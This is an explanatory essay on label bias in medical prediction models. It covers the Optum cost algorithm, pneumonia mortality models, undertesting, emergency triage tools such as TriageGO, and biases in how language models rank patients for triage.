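Suppose two groups of 100 patients are all equally ill. The illness leads to the label in 80 patients in the first group but only 60 in the second, perhaps because the second group lives further from a hospital. A calibrated model gives everyone in the first group a score of 0.8 and everyone in the second a score of 0.6. If the threshold for extra care is 0.7, everyone in the first group gets it and no one in the second does. Nobody in the second group can score above 0.6, even if they are certain to be ill. When illness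 is uncertain, the formula also implies that if two patients from different groups have the same score, the one from the second group is a third more likely to be ill (0.8 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 1.33).

*A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl, 2024) uses the term label bias for cases where the relationship between a proxy and what it stands for differs systematically between groups. A proxy can have this fault even if it tracks need quite well on average.

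### Patients who cost less

The best-documented case is a commercial algorithm that American health systems use to select patients for care-management programmes, which have limited places and provide dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues obtained the algorithm's scores, inputs and label from a large academic hospital, along with the health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients. The hospital automatically identified patients for its programme if they scored above the 97th percentile. If they scored above the 55th, it asked their own doctors to consider enrolling them.

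The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, with diagnoses, procedures, drugs and costs but not race, to predict a patient's total medical spending in the next year. It predicted spending about equally well for Black and White patients, so a calibration check by race on spending, the algorithm's own label, would have shown almost no problem. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. At the median score, the figures were $5,147 and $4,995.

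Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. A count of diagnoses partly reflects how often someone sees a doctor, so Obermeyer and colleagues also compared blood pressure and laboratory results. At the same score, Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol.

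Differences in spending explain the gap. Among people with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients. They had lower costs for surgery and specialists and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis, as we might expect if they got less care early and more care late. Everyone in the study had insurance. Obermeyer and colleagues list other possible causes, including transport, work and childcare, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients, but they could not separate these with their data.

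The study's most quoted result is that removing the bias would raise the Black share of patients automatically identified for the programme from 17.7% to 46.5%. This figure comes from a simulated swap, not a retrained model. The simulation replaced White patients just above the threshold with Black patients just below it who had more chronic conditions, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. The swap relies on conditions that a real model would have to predict. It also offers the vacated places only to Black patients, although some White patients below the threshold must have been just as sick. The 46.5% therefore indicates how large the gap was better than it predicts who would enter the programme under a fair label.

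For that forecast, the researchers trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the label each was trained to predict. Avoidable costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model scored highest, among patients held back from training.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
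|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The three models perform similarly on most measures, but the choice of label nearly doubles the number of Black patients in the top group.

Optum, the subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth that developed the algorithm, repeated the analysis on 3.7 million commercially insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Obermeyer and colleagues then worked with the company, without pay, on a version that kept the inputs and training process but predicted an index combining health with cost. This cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. They hoped to put an improved predictor into a later release, but Optum did not say at the time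 whether it would add the changes to its product.

### The case for predicting cost

There are decent reasons to choose cost. Insurers already record it for every member, and it measures a broken hip and a failing kidney in the same unit. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* describes spending as a common benchmark for medical need. The Society of Actuaries compared the accuracy of ten widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost. Care-management programmes exist partly to save money, and the patients who will cost the most might seem to offer the largest savings.

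The hospital data allow a rough test of the argument about savings. According to Obermeyer and colleagues, these programmes work mainly by preventing the sudden deteriorations that put people in hospital, and they actually increase spending on primary care and help at home. An insurer that cared only about money should therefore look at avoidable costs. The patients picked by the total-cost model accounted for 18.7% of these, and those picked by the chronic-conditions model for 18.2%, a difference within the margin of error. The model trained on avoidable costs did better than either, at 21.5%, and also selected half as many Black patients again as the total-cost model. So total cost was not the best label even for saving money, at least at this hospital. (The test is rough because these are costs that patients incurred, and the study did not measure how many of them a nurse could have prevented.)

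In a statement reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Optum called the researchers' conclusion "misleading" because the cost model is only one of many elements in selecting patients, and the doctor's expertise is the most important. The study's enrolment data allow a check on this defence. Of the patients the hospital eventually enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random from those with similar scores would have given 18.3%, while picking those with the worst predicted health from the same score bands would have given 26.9%. Doctors therefore corrected a little of the bias at most, though they may not have had much chance to do more, since practice site and other administrative rules also affected who could enrol.

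The company also thanked the researchers for confirming that the model was "highly predictive of cost", and according to Healthcare Finance News it called the hospital's use of the model misleading too. This defence has some merit, because an insurer setting next year's budget needs to forecast spending, and the forecast should include the $1,801 less spending. But Obermeyer and colleagues give the algorithm's stated goal as predicting complex health needs in order to target a programme that manages them, and cost is the wrong label for that goal.

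### Patients whom treatment saved

Whether a patient dies depends on the treatment they get as well as on how sick they were, so death is an imperfect label for need, even though it seems much safer than cost because hospitals rarely miscount deaths and death is obviously connected to need.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large American project in the mid-1990s in which researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. On one dataset, a neural network reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each input a visible weight. A third system, which learned readable rules, produced a rule that patients with asthma had a *lower* risk of dying from pneumonia. This pattern was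 real, because hospitals usually sent patients with both conditions straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

Suppose that a patient with asthma has a 20% chance of dying at home and a 5% chance in intensive care, while another patient has an 8% chance at home and a 7% chance on an ordinary ward. A model trained on the outcomes of similar patients who received this hospital care will score the first patient at 5% and the second at 7%. A hospital that uses those scores to decide whom to send home will start with the first patient, who is in more danger at home. The hospital needs to know each patient's risk of death without hospital care, but its records only show deaths under the care that patients received.

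The researchers concluded that the neural network must have learned the asthma pattern too, and that it might have learned others that nobody could see. They decided not to use it on patients. The logistic regression model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could find that weight and change it.

Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with 14,199 pneumonia patients, about one in nine of whom had died, and a newer kind of model that fits a separate curve for each input. It was the most accurate of the five methods they compared. It again predicted a lower risk for people with asthma, and also for people with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these last two groups also get earlier or more aggressive care, though they hadn't confirmed it. Someone who knows how hospitals treat these patients has to check, because a lower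 death rate could also mean that the patients are in less danger, and a statistical test alone can't distinguish the two explanations.

Treatment biases a model that predicts deaths in the opposite direction from one that predicts spending. Patients who get too little care cost less, so a spending model ranks them too low, but they may die more often, so a mortality model may rank them higher. Patients who get good care cost more and may die less often, so the spending model ranks them higher and the mortality model may rank them lower. A hospital that switched from predicting cost to predicting mortality would serve neglected patients better, but could give too little priority to the patients its staff are best at saving.

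### Patients nobody tested

The pneumonia dataset usually recorded a value as zero when nobody had measured it or staff assumed it was normal, so 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of 0. Caruana and colleagues' model also predicted a lower risk for patients without a result for blood urea nitrogen, a test of kidney function, presumably because doctors do not order it for people who look well. The lower estimate is sensible as long as doctors are good at telling who is well.

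The assumption does more damage when it affects the label. Many models of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, define the condition partly by laboratory tests, so an untested patient counts as not having had it. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022) explains that developers usually accept this because a model trained only on tested patients might not work for anyone else. If the tests are accurate, *c* in the formula is the chance that an ill patient gets tested. When doctors test one group less than another at the same level of risk, the first group's missed cases enter the data as healthy people. The model then gives similar patients low scores, doctors who follow the scores order fewer tests, and developers train the next model on the resulting data.

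Chang and colleagues measured the effect in a simulation, where they could know who was really ill. They created two equally large groups of patients, gave each patient a risk score based on ten measurements, and counted everyone with a score of 5 or more as ill. One group had higher risk on average. They tested every ill patient in the lower-risk group. In the higher-risk group, they raised the score needed for a test in steps from 5 to 7, so more ill patients went untested at each step. As they did, the gap between the groups in how well the model ranked patients (AUC) widened. When they reversed the roles and undertested the lower-risk group, the gap never exceeded 0.01, even when nearly all of that group's ill patients went untested. The group had so few ill patients that losing them barely changed the training data.

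Their mathematical analysis also shows that if the two groups have identical records and risks, undertesting one of them creates no gap, because the model cannot distinguish them. These results are about ranking, though. A model trained with many missing cases could rank patients correctly and still give them probabilities too low to cross a threshold.

Real differences in testing are usually smaller than those in the simulation. Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024), in *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias*, matched Black and White emergency patients at hospitals in Boston and Ann Arbor on age, sex, main complaint and triage level. In Boston, doctors ordered a blood count for 63.0% of White patients and 61.3% of Black patients, and a blood culture, which looks for infection in the bloodstream, for 10.3% and 9.5%. If the extra cultures needed to match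 the White rate would have been positive as often as the others, a label based on cultures would catch about 8% fewer infections in Black patients than it would with equal testing. The actual gap is probably smaller, since doctors tend to test the most likely cases first.

Troponin, the blood test for heart damage, showed the opposite pattern. Doctors ordered it for 19.3% of Black and 17.2% of White patients in Boston, and the gap in Ann Arbor was almost the same. A label built on troponin might therefore favour Black patients, so missing tests may not always hurt the same group. White patients were more likely to be admitted at both hospitals, which matters for emergency department models that use admission as their label.

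A lower testing rate does not prove that doctors missed anything. In *Race and Ethnicity and Diagnostic Testing for Common Conditions*, Ellenbogen, Weygandt and colleagues (2024) studied 3.7 million emergency visits that ended in a discharge for chest pain, fainting, abdominal pain, or nausea and vomiting. Black patients again had lower odds of being tested than White patients, but the researchers suggest that doctors may be giving White patients tests they don't need. If those extra tests find nothing, they don't change the labels the model learns from, so they don't harm the model.

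Doctors could be overtesting some patients and undertesting others. *Diagnosing Physician Error* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2022) compared doctors' decisions to test for heart attack with a model's estimate of each patient's risk, then used patients' outcomes to judge those decisions. Doctors tested many patients at predictably low risk, who did not benefit, and left others at predictably high risk untested. One likely reason is that they give too much weight to obvious signs such as chest pain. A patient whose heart attack causes only nausea and tiredness is then less likely to be tested, which makes a model more likely to learn from that case that those symptoms are harmless.

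Strokes give the clearest evidence of missed cases, because later records can reveal a stroke that the first doctor missed. *Disparate Treatment and Outcomes in Emergency Departments* (Philip and Ozkaya, 2024) used such records and found that doctors in Florida missed strokes about twice as often in Black patients as in others, mostly because they tested Black patients less. If they missed, say, 20% of strokes in Black patients and 10% in others, a model trained on the diagnosis at the first visit would have a *c* of 0.8 for Black patients and 0.9 for others. For the same number of actual strokes, that label would catch about 11% fewer in Black patients, a somewhat larger gap than the 8% for blood cultures.

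### Why more data does not help

Biased predictions sometimes come from too little data about a group, as people often assume, but they can also come from biased labels. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) treats these as separate faults, and the example with two equally ill groups shows why the distinction matters. If the training data included only ten patients from the second group, the model's estimate for them could easily fall anywhere between 0.3 and 0.9. Collecting data on ten thousand more would fix that imprecision, and the estimate would settle at 0.6. The second group would then always fall below the threshold, whereas with only ten patients its estimate would sometimes have cleared the threshold by chance.

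Adding information to patient records can make the allocation of care worse. Suppose that at first nothing in the record distinguishes the two groups. The model then gives all 200 patients a score of 0.7, the average of 0.8 and 0.6, and treats them alike, as it should. If the developers add the patient's postcode, the scores split into 0.8 and 0.6, predictions of the label improve, and the second group loses its care. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) gives a condition under which developers should leave a feature out. After accounting for the other features, the feature must be correlated with the label in one direction and with the true outcome in the other. Postcode would meet this condition if the group living further away were slightly sicker than the first and still got the label less often. However, developers cannot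 calculate the correlation with the true outcome without some measure of that outcome.

An auditor who checked calibration group by group would prefer the model with postcodes. Without them, the model predicts 70 labels in each group, but there are 80 in the first and 60 in the second. With them, it predicts both totals correctly. Mhasawade and colleagues make the same point about a common remedy for unfairness, fitting a separate model for each group. This can remove unfairness with respect to the label while creating it with respect to need. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) notes that an algorithm can satisfy fairness criteria for groups while "fundamentally predicting the wrong quantity".

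Testing the model on new patients fails to reveal the error for the same reason. If hospitals also sent the new pneumonia patients with asthma to intensive care, those patients will also have survived, and the asthma rule will appear correct. Removing the group label from the model's inputs doesn't help much either. Optum's algorithm didn't use race as an input, but the insurance claims still reflected enough of the difference between racial groups to bias its results.

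A second measure of need that is independent of the label exposes the fault, as blood pressure and laboratory results did for the cost algorithm. *RISED* (2026), a framework for evaluating medical AI before launch, requires this independence for any check on need. But the second measure can share the label's bias. Laboratory results exist only for people who had the test, and a diagnosis exists only if somebody made it. Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues could measure the gaps in testing at two hospitals but not how far those gaps would distort a model, because nobody knows which untested patients were ill.

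## What do triage models learn from admissions, intensive care and nurses' scores, and whom do they miss?

Emergency departments record several things that could stand in for need. Developers have trained models to predict the triage level the nurse assigned, whether the hospital admitted the patient, and whether the patient went to intensive care or died. The models' inputs differ much less. Most use age, sex, vital signs, main complaint and how the patient arrived, and some add known illnesses. When two models disagree about who should go first, it is often because they were trained to predict different things.

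### The nurse's level

Every visit has a triage level, so it is the easiest label to obtain. Arora and Taylor, in *Using TeleTriage to Model the Risk of Hospital Admission*, trained a model on records from two Oxfordshire hospitals. The model predicts the category that staff would assign ("major injury", "minor injury" or "urgent care") from what the department knows when a patient registers. They aim to categorize patients sooner, because clinical triage comes after registration and is prone to interruptions.

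A model like this copies nurses, including the mistakes that most of them make. It may do slightly better than a typical nurse, because averaging over many nurses removes individual slips. The Kaiser nurses put about a third of critically ill patients at level 3 or a less urgent level. A perfect copy of them would do the same, and comparing its levels with other nurses' levels would not reveal the mistake.

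Some of the shared mistakes probably concern race and sex. Joseph, Kennedy and colleagues (2023), in *Race and Ethnicity and Primary Language in Emergency Department Triage*, studied 249,829 visits to seven emergency departments and found that nurses gave Black and Hispanic patients less urgent levels than White patients, yet doctors evaluated the Black and Hispanic patients more intensively for the same main symptoms. If those patients needed the extra attention, the nurses had ranked them too low, and a model trained on the nurses' levels would learn the same mistake. Fine, Reis and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic Factors Associated with Triage Acuity, Admission and Length of Stay*, found after adjustment that nurses were more likely to rate men as urgent than women. The models that Guerra-Adames and colleagues trained on nurses' decisions learned a small gap of the same kind.

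Developers can avoid training a model on the nurse's triage level by having experts assign a better one. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Predicting Triage in Emergency Departments* (Lansiaux, 2026) did this for 657 adult visits in Lille. Three senior emergency physicians chose a level on the six-level French scale from the vital signs and a transcript of the nurse's interview, without seeing the nurse's level or what happened next. They disagreed on 24% of cases and settled those by discussion and a vote. The best of three models, which combines a French language model with decision trees, matched the physicians' final level 90% of the time.

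That 90% is doubtful. Lansiaux also reports perfect accuracy on the training data and about 50% on the validation data. Four-fifths of the patients were in the training set, so the weighted average of those two figures is exactly 90%, and the headline result may largely reflect memorization of the training data. The paper also lists identical numbers of patients at every level for the nurses and the physicians, which is hard to reconcile with the nurses' poor score. Only four patients were at the most urgent level, so the study provides almost no evidence about undertriage of the sickest. Expert labels remain a sensible idea, but each patient requires three senior doctors, so few hospitals will collect enough labels to include many rare emergencies.

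### Admission

In *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions*, Licoppe, An and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on 376,211 visits to a Boston teaching hospital, 37% of which ended in admission. It reached an AUC of 0.838 with a sensitivity of 61%. It failed to flag about 16,000 of the roughly 42,000 admitted patients in the test data.

The nurse's triage level is one of the model's inputs, so any disparity in those levels enters the model directly. The researchers also dropped 11.5% of visits because a value was missing or a vital sign fell outside the range they considered feasible, which excluded temperatures below 96 or above 104 degrees Fahrenheit (35.6 and 40 °C) and oxygen saturations below 70%. Some of those readings must be typing errors. But a very low temperature can be a sign of severe sepsis, and staff may skip some routine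 measurements when a patient is collapsing, so the data probably left out some of the sickest patients.

Admission depends on more than illness, because a doctor must decide that a patient needs a bed and the hospital must find one. Of two people with the same mild pneumonia, the one who lives alone is more likely to be admitted. A full hospital can raise the threshold for admission. Crowding in the emergency department seems to have the opposite effect. Research that Arora and Taylor cite found that crowded departments were more likely to admit patients and to triage them as high-acuity.

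Cava Lab's *What Drives Disparities in Emergency Admissions?* (2025) points out that a decision to admit may follow from an earlier decision to order a test or give a drug, so a disparity can begin hours before staff consider admission. The group's underlying study, *Deciphering the influence of demographic factors on the treatment of pediatric patients* (2025), found racial disparities in admission across 339,400 visits to one American children's hospital, after adjusting for the main complaint, insurance, deprivation and other illnesses.

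In the Boston data, the hospital admitted 43% of White patients, 29% of Black patients and 25% of Hispanic patients. When Licoppe and colleagues gave the model each patient's race, it predicted admission barely better than before, with the AUC rising from 0.838 to 0.839. But the average predicted chance of admission rose by 1.9 points for White patients and fell by 3.1 points for Black patients and 5.0 for Hispanic patients. The smaller falls in their abstract come from a version that made the groups equal in size. The model given race would rank patients' need better only if Black and Hispanic patients really were less ill than White patients with the same recorded signs, and admission records can't show whether they were.

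An admission label most obviously leaves out patients whom the department treats quickly and sends home, such as the patient with anaphylaxis. Arora and Taylor say that triage and admission forecasting have different aims, and that a patient with a high risk of admission need not go ahead of one who requires immediate intervention. They intend their forecast largely for requesting beds early, which is a reasonable use.

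Triage models also miss a less obvious group, the patients who give up and leave. Teeple, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the impact of missingness on racial disparities in predictive performance*, studied 61,782 visits by Black and White adults to Johns Hopkins Hospital, where 15.1% of Black patients and 12.6% of White patients left without being seen. If developers keep these visits in the training data, they count as visits that did not need admission. Many of these patients presumably left because a nurse had ranked them low and they had waited for hours. If the nurse ranked them too low, their visits still become evidence for ranking similar patients low.

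### Resource use

The ESI asks nurses to predict resource use at step C. A developer could reasonably train a model to do this, but few seem to have published one. *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, a systematic review by Ashour, Sami and colleagues (2026), grouped its performance studies by outcome, and none of the groups was resource use. Sax, who led the Kaiser audits, has a project to help nurses predict both acuity and resource needs. But the outcomes she names in *Machine Learning to Improve Patient Triage in the Emergency Department*, a page from the US health research agency AHRQ, are critical illness and hospital admission. So there is no good performance figure for resource use to compare with the others.

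A resource label ranks people too high if their complaint usually leads to several tests, whether or not the tests find anything. It ranks people too low if they need one thing fast, such as concentrated dextrose for dangerously low blood sugar, or if doctors tend to investigate them less than they should. The direction of the racial bias is also hard to predict. In the seven-hospital study, Joseph and colleagues found that Black and Hispanic patients were evaluated more intensively, but their study at a single teaching hospital a year earlier had found the opposite, so a resource label could move the same patient up at one hospital and down at another.

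### Intensive care, death and emergency surgery

Intensive care and death are closer than admission to what a triage nurse worries about. TriageGO, the Johns Hopkins tool, has three models, which predict a critical outcome (intensive care or death in hospital), emergency surgery within 12 hours of leaving the department, and admission. According to Levin, Steinhart and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, the tool recommends level 1 or 2 if the risk of either of the first two outcomes is high enough, and sorts everyone else into levels 3 to 5 by their chance of admission. This approach is sensible, but it means that most patients in the waiting room are still ranked by admission, with all its faults.

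Teeple and colleagues retrained a version of the tool on the Johns Hopkins visits. Its AUC for critical outcomes was 0.85 among Black patients and 0.84 among White patients. The surgery model had much lower AUCs, at 0.74 and 0.63 respectively.

The error rates in the study imply that only about 2% of visits ended in a critical outcome, so a model has few examples to learn from, and fewer still for children. Goto, Camargo and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Learning–Based Prediction of Clinical Outcomes for Children During Emergency Department Triage*, also acknowledge that departments may have different criteria for intensive care. The same wheezing child could be a critical case in one hospital's data and an ordinary admission in another's. The definition can vary even for a single tool. The Johns Hopkins version counted only patients who went *directly* to intensive care, so it would not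 count someone who spent a night on an ordinary ward, deteriorated, moved to intensive care and survived.

Treatment affects these labels too, as it did for the pneumonia patients with asthma. The Johns Hopkins models may have learned a rule similar to the asthma rule. Of the ten recorded conditions that mattered most to the predictions, nine raised a patient's predicted risk, and high blood pressure lowered it. High blood pressure isn't protective, but people with the diagnosis on file may see doctors regularly and come in with milder problems, or the model may be offsetting other conditions that often accompany it. The pattern is worth checking either way, because the diagnosis was on file at triage for 23% of Black patients' visits and about 15% of White patients' visits.

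The table shows which patients gain and which lose under each label. The examples are illustrative, and a good model with other inputs may identify some of the patients who would otherwise be missed.

| Label | Ranked too low despite real need | Ranked high without urgent need |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse's level | A patient with a dangerous medical history and a mild complaint | A patient whose complaint sounds worse than it is |
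| Admission | A patient with anaphylaxis who recovers and goes home | A stable patient who cannot manage alone at home |
| Resource use | A patient with low blood sugar who needs one injection | A stable patient whose complaint calls for routine blood tests and a scan |
| Intensive care or death | A patient in severe pain, or one whom fast treatment rescued | A patient near the end of a long illness whom speed cannot help |
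| Emergency surgery | A patient with sepsis or a severe asthma attack | A patient with a broken ankle who gets an evening slot in theatre |

Combining labels can still miss patients who need urgent care. A patient with anaphylaxis who goes home, for instance, is a negative example for all three of TriageGO's models.

### Why a high AUC does not fix the number missed

Ashour and colleagues' October 2026 review included 27 studies of digital triage, but only four were similar enough to pool. These tested models that predict critical care or deterioration in adults, and their pooled AUC was 0.874 (confidence interval 0.845 to 0.898). In each study the model ranked patients better than conventional triage did, with an AUC 0.065 to 0.12 higher. Results varied considerably between studies, and the researchers estimate that the AUC in a new setting would likely fall between 0.80 and 0.92. The studies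 of admission were too different to pool, but the models' AUCs ranged from 0.80 to 0.93, compared with 0.72 to 0.80 for conventional triage.

The models seem to rank patients better on these labels, but it is less clear how many people they would miss. Most of the studies did not report sensitivity and specificity (the share of patients without the outcome whom a model correctly leaves unflagged) at a comparable cut-off, and reporting of calibration was patchy. The reviewers rated only one of 14 prediction-model studies as at low risk of bias, mainly because of weaknesses in how researchers analysed and validated their models.

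The AUC averages a model's performance over every possible cut-off, so two models with the same AUC can perform very differently at the one cut-off a department uses. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients are critically ill, and two models both have an AUC of 0.75. Model A ranks ten of the 20 above everyone else and scatters the other ten at random. Model B ranks all 20 above three-quarters of the other patients and below the remaining quarter. If the department can treat 50 people as urgent, model A catches about ten of the critically ill and model B catches none. If it can treat 300 people as urgent, model A catches about 13 and model B catches all 20.

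The same thing happens with real models. When Licoppe and colleagues added race to their admission model, its AUC rose by 0.001 and its sensitivity fell from 61.3% to 59.2%. In the test data, the model missed about 880 more admitted patients but raised about 850 fewer false alarms.

The Johns Hopkins results are starker. At a cut-off of 10% risk, which separates level 2 from level 3, the critical-outcome model missed 67% of the Black patients and 70% of the White patients who had the outcome. Its AUC was about 0.85, but AUC doesn't show how many patients a model misses at a particular cut-off. At the reported rates, about 220 of every 10,000 visits by Black patients would end in a critical outcome. The model would flag around 75 of these and miss around 150, while raising some 310 false alarms. A lower cut-off would catch more of them but raise more false alarms. These figures describe one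 of three retrained models, so a patient it misses may still get a high level from the surgery model.

Ashour and colleagues used the published results to estimate how many patients AI-assisted triage would affect. In their scenarios, it led to 12 to 38 fewer missed critical illnesses and 45 to 120 more unnecessary escalations per 10,000 visits. Most departments would probably accept that trade-off. But these are projections from the minority of studies that reported a usable cut-off. Where a study did not report how common critical illness was, the reviewers typically assumed 5 to 10%, at least twice the rate that the Johns Hopkins figures imply. A lower rate would proportionally reduce the number of avoided misses.

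### TriageGO in use at three departments

Unlike most of these models, TriageGO has gone into daily use. Taylor and colleagues published a clinical evaluation in *NEJM AI* in 2025, and Levin and colleagues summarise its main results in their later study of the tool's finances. Three emergency departments in one American health system introduced the tool at different times between May 2021 and April 2023. Taylor and colleagues compared visits in the 180 days before each site introduced it with visits in the 180 days after, using 174,648 visits in total. Nurses saw a recommended triage level within seconds, with a short explanation in plain language, and could accept or reject the recommendation.

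| Triage level | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 27.3% | 24.9% |
| 3 | 48.8% | 39.7% |
| 4 or 5 | 23.9% | 35.4% |

The tool moved many patients out of the crowded middle band, as its developers wanted, and most of them moved down. Median length of stay fell from 311 to 292 minutes, and Taylor and colleagues attributed about 16 of those 19 minutes to the tool after adjusting for other factors. The departments also handled 9.6% more visits.

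The important figure for safety is how many critically ill patients nurses flagged before and after the change. Hinson, Levin and colleagues (2025) examined this by patient group in *Enhancing Emergency Department Triage Equity With Artificial Intelligence*. AI CERTs, a company that sells AI certifications, reports that they found sensitivity for high-severity cases rose by 7.7 percentage points among Black patients and 2.4 among White patients, which narrowed the gap between them. If that holds up, it is a real achievement. Nurses put a smaller share of patients in the top two levels after the change, so they cannot have raised sensitivity simply by calling more people urgent.

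This before-and-after study has no comparison department that went without the tool over the same months, so seasonal changes can look like effects of the tool. With 180 days on either side, each site compares one half of the year with the other. A department that started in May 2021 would be comparing a pandemic winter with the following summer and autumn, and one that started in April 2023 would also be comparing winter with summer. Summer brings more minor injuries and fewer respiratory infections, which could shift patients towards levels 4 and 5 even without the software. Ashour and colleagues rated the equity study as at serious risk of bias for this kind of reason.

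The tool may also influence the outcome researchers use to judge it. If a patient gets level 2 because of the tool, a doctor sees them sooner, perhaps in a monitored room, and may be more willing to request an intensive care bed. The patient would then count as a critical case that the nurse correctly flagged.

My larger worry would be a different one if this were a purchasing decision: the evaluation and the tool share their labels.

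About 12,000 more patients were in levels 4 and 5 after the change. The outcomes that TriageGO predicts can show harm to these patients only if they died in hospital, went to intensive care, had surgery or were admitted. If a nurse put a patient with anaphylaxis at level 4 and the patient got adrenaline late, suffered for an hour and went home, the visit would count as correct triage. *AI-enabled triage tool improves ED capacity, equity at Yale New Haven Health*, a webinar advertisement in Becker's Hospital Review, describes the "safe reclassification" of 18.7% of mid-acuity patients. The 18.7% is the relative fall in level 3's share of visits. Showing that the reclassification was safe would require evidence of what happened to the patients who moved down, including return visits and deaths at home.

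The people who evaluated the tool also have a stake in it. Johns Hopkins University, Hinson and Levin are entitled to royalties from the tool, according to a disclosure in ACEP Now. Three of the seven researchers on the equity study list Beckman Coulter, the tool's vendor, as an affiliation. Researchers from Danaher, Beckman Coulter's parent company, and Radiometer, another Danaher business, worked on the financial study. These ties don't make the results wrong, but no independent team has yet repeated them with a comparison group.

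### Errors by race, sex, age and language

Race has received the most attention. In the Johns Hopkins data, Teeple and colleagues found that the critical-outcome model missed a slightly higher share of White patients than Black patients (70% against 67%), while the admission model missed a slightly higher share of Black patients (42% against 39%). These small differences are mildly reassuring, but a Black patient would not count as missed if doctors should have sent them to intensive care and did not.

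The study mainly aimed to test the effect of gaps in the medical record. According to Teeple's dissertation, *Missingness and Equity of Clinical Model Predictive Performance*, doctors underdiagnose many conditions in Black patients, so a model that relies on recorded illnesses may underestimate their risk. At triage, about 36% of visits had no illnesses on file, among both Black and White patients. By the end of the visit, the figure had fallen to 24% for Black patients and 20% for White patients.

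When the researchers gave the models these fuller lists, the share of critical outcomes missed fell to 58% in both groups. Some of the added illnesses began or were discovered only after triage, so no tool could have used all of them, but the results held when the researchers excluded added diagnoses of sepsis and acute kidney injury. Better records would probably help everyone, but would not by themselves do much about racial disparities. The test also misses illnesses that nobody diagnosed during the visit, including those of patients who left before seeing a doctor.

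There is little openly available evidence on how TriageGO performs by patients' language. Ashour and colleagues project fewer missed critical illnesses among some minority groups and among patients with limited English, but they base this largely on the three-site equity study and warn that it is not an observed reduction in inequity. There seem to be no openly available figures on whom the tool misses by sex or age, though it uses both as inputs.

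The review found that researchers seldom analysed subgroups, and Licoppe and colleagues focused on how race shifts predictions rather than on how many sick patients in each group a model misses. Even the studies that did examine missed patients by subgroup left some people out. The Johns Hopkins analysis excluded under-18s, people with psychiatric complaints and anyone without a full set of vital signs at triage. (The article lists these as inclusion criteria, but its youngest patient was 18, so they must be exclusions.) It therefore gives no error rate for suicidal adults or for patients who arrived too ill for the nurse to finish taking readings.

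## Whom do language models place too low in the queue?

Nobody chose a label for a general-purpose language model such as GPT-5 or Claude, as someone did for TriageGO and each of the admission models. Its developers trained it to predict the next piece of text in a large collection of writing, then tuned it to give answers that people rate as helpful and safe. When a nurse or patient asks it how urgent a case is, the answer depends on that writing, the tuning and the wording of the question.

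Requiring a model to answer in a fixed format can make it underrate an emergency. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave each of five models the same description of an asthma attack, 25 times with an instruction to pick one of four letters for urgency and 25 times without it. Gemini 3.1 Pro never picked the emergency letter, GPT-5.2 picked it 4 times and Gemini 3 Flash 6 times, but all three correctly recommended emergency care every time they could answer in prose. The two Claude models were right in both formats. A developer who added the letters just to make the output easier to process could change who gets sent to hospital.

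The training text also probably lacks hospitals' own triage habits, which staff learn on the job and seldom publish, as Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*. They showed GPT-4o the 40 most similar past patients and the levels nurses had assigned them. On 1,000 records from a Boston hospital, the share of patients it placed below the nurse's level fell from 32% to 14%, while the share it placed above rose from 11% to 18%. This method reintroduces the nurse's level as a label through the prompt, along with its faults.

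### Patients with a stigma in the record

In *Outcome-grounded effect of clinically stigmatizing information*, which appeared in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2026, Philip Jarrett and colleagues at UT Southwestern Medical Center in Dallas checked language models' triage choices against what later happened to the patients. According to UT Southwestern's announcement, *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026), they took real records from emergency departments at Stanford and at Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston and paired patients who looked about equally ill on arrival, only one of whom later deteriorated. The researchers asked three open-source models, which the announcement does not name, which patient in each pair was more likely to get worse and should go first. Given only neutral clinical information, all three scored well above the 50% expected from guessing.

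The researchers then added one detail and asked the models again. *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) reports that they ran 221,556 comparisons with 18 kinds of detail. A reversal was harmful if the detail made the model switch away from the patient who later deteriorated. Describing that patient as a heavy user of the emergency department caused harmful reversals in every model and at both hospitals, in up to 9.4% of comparisons. Mentioning a history of psychiatric emergencies caused them in up to 9.5%.

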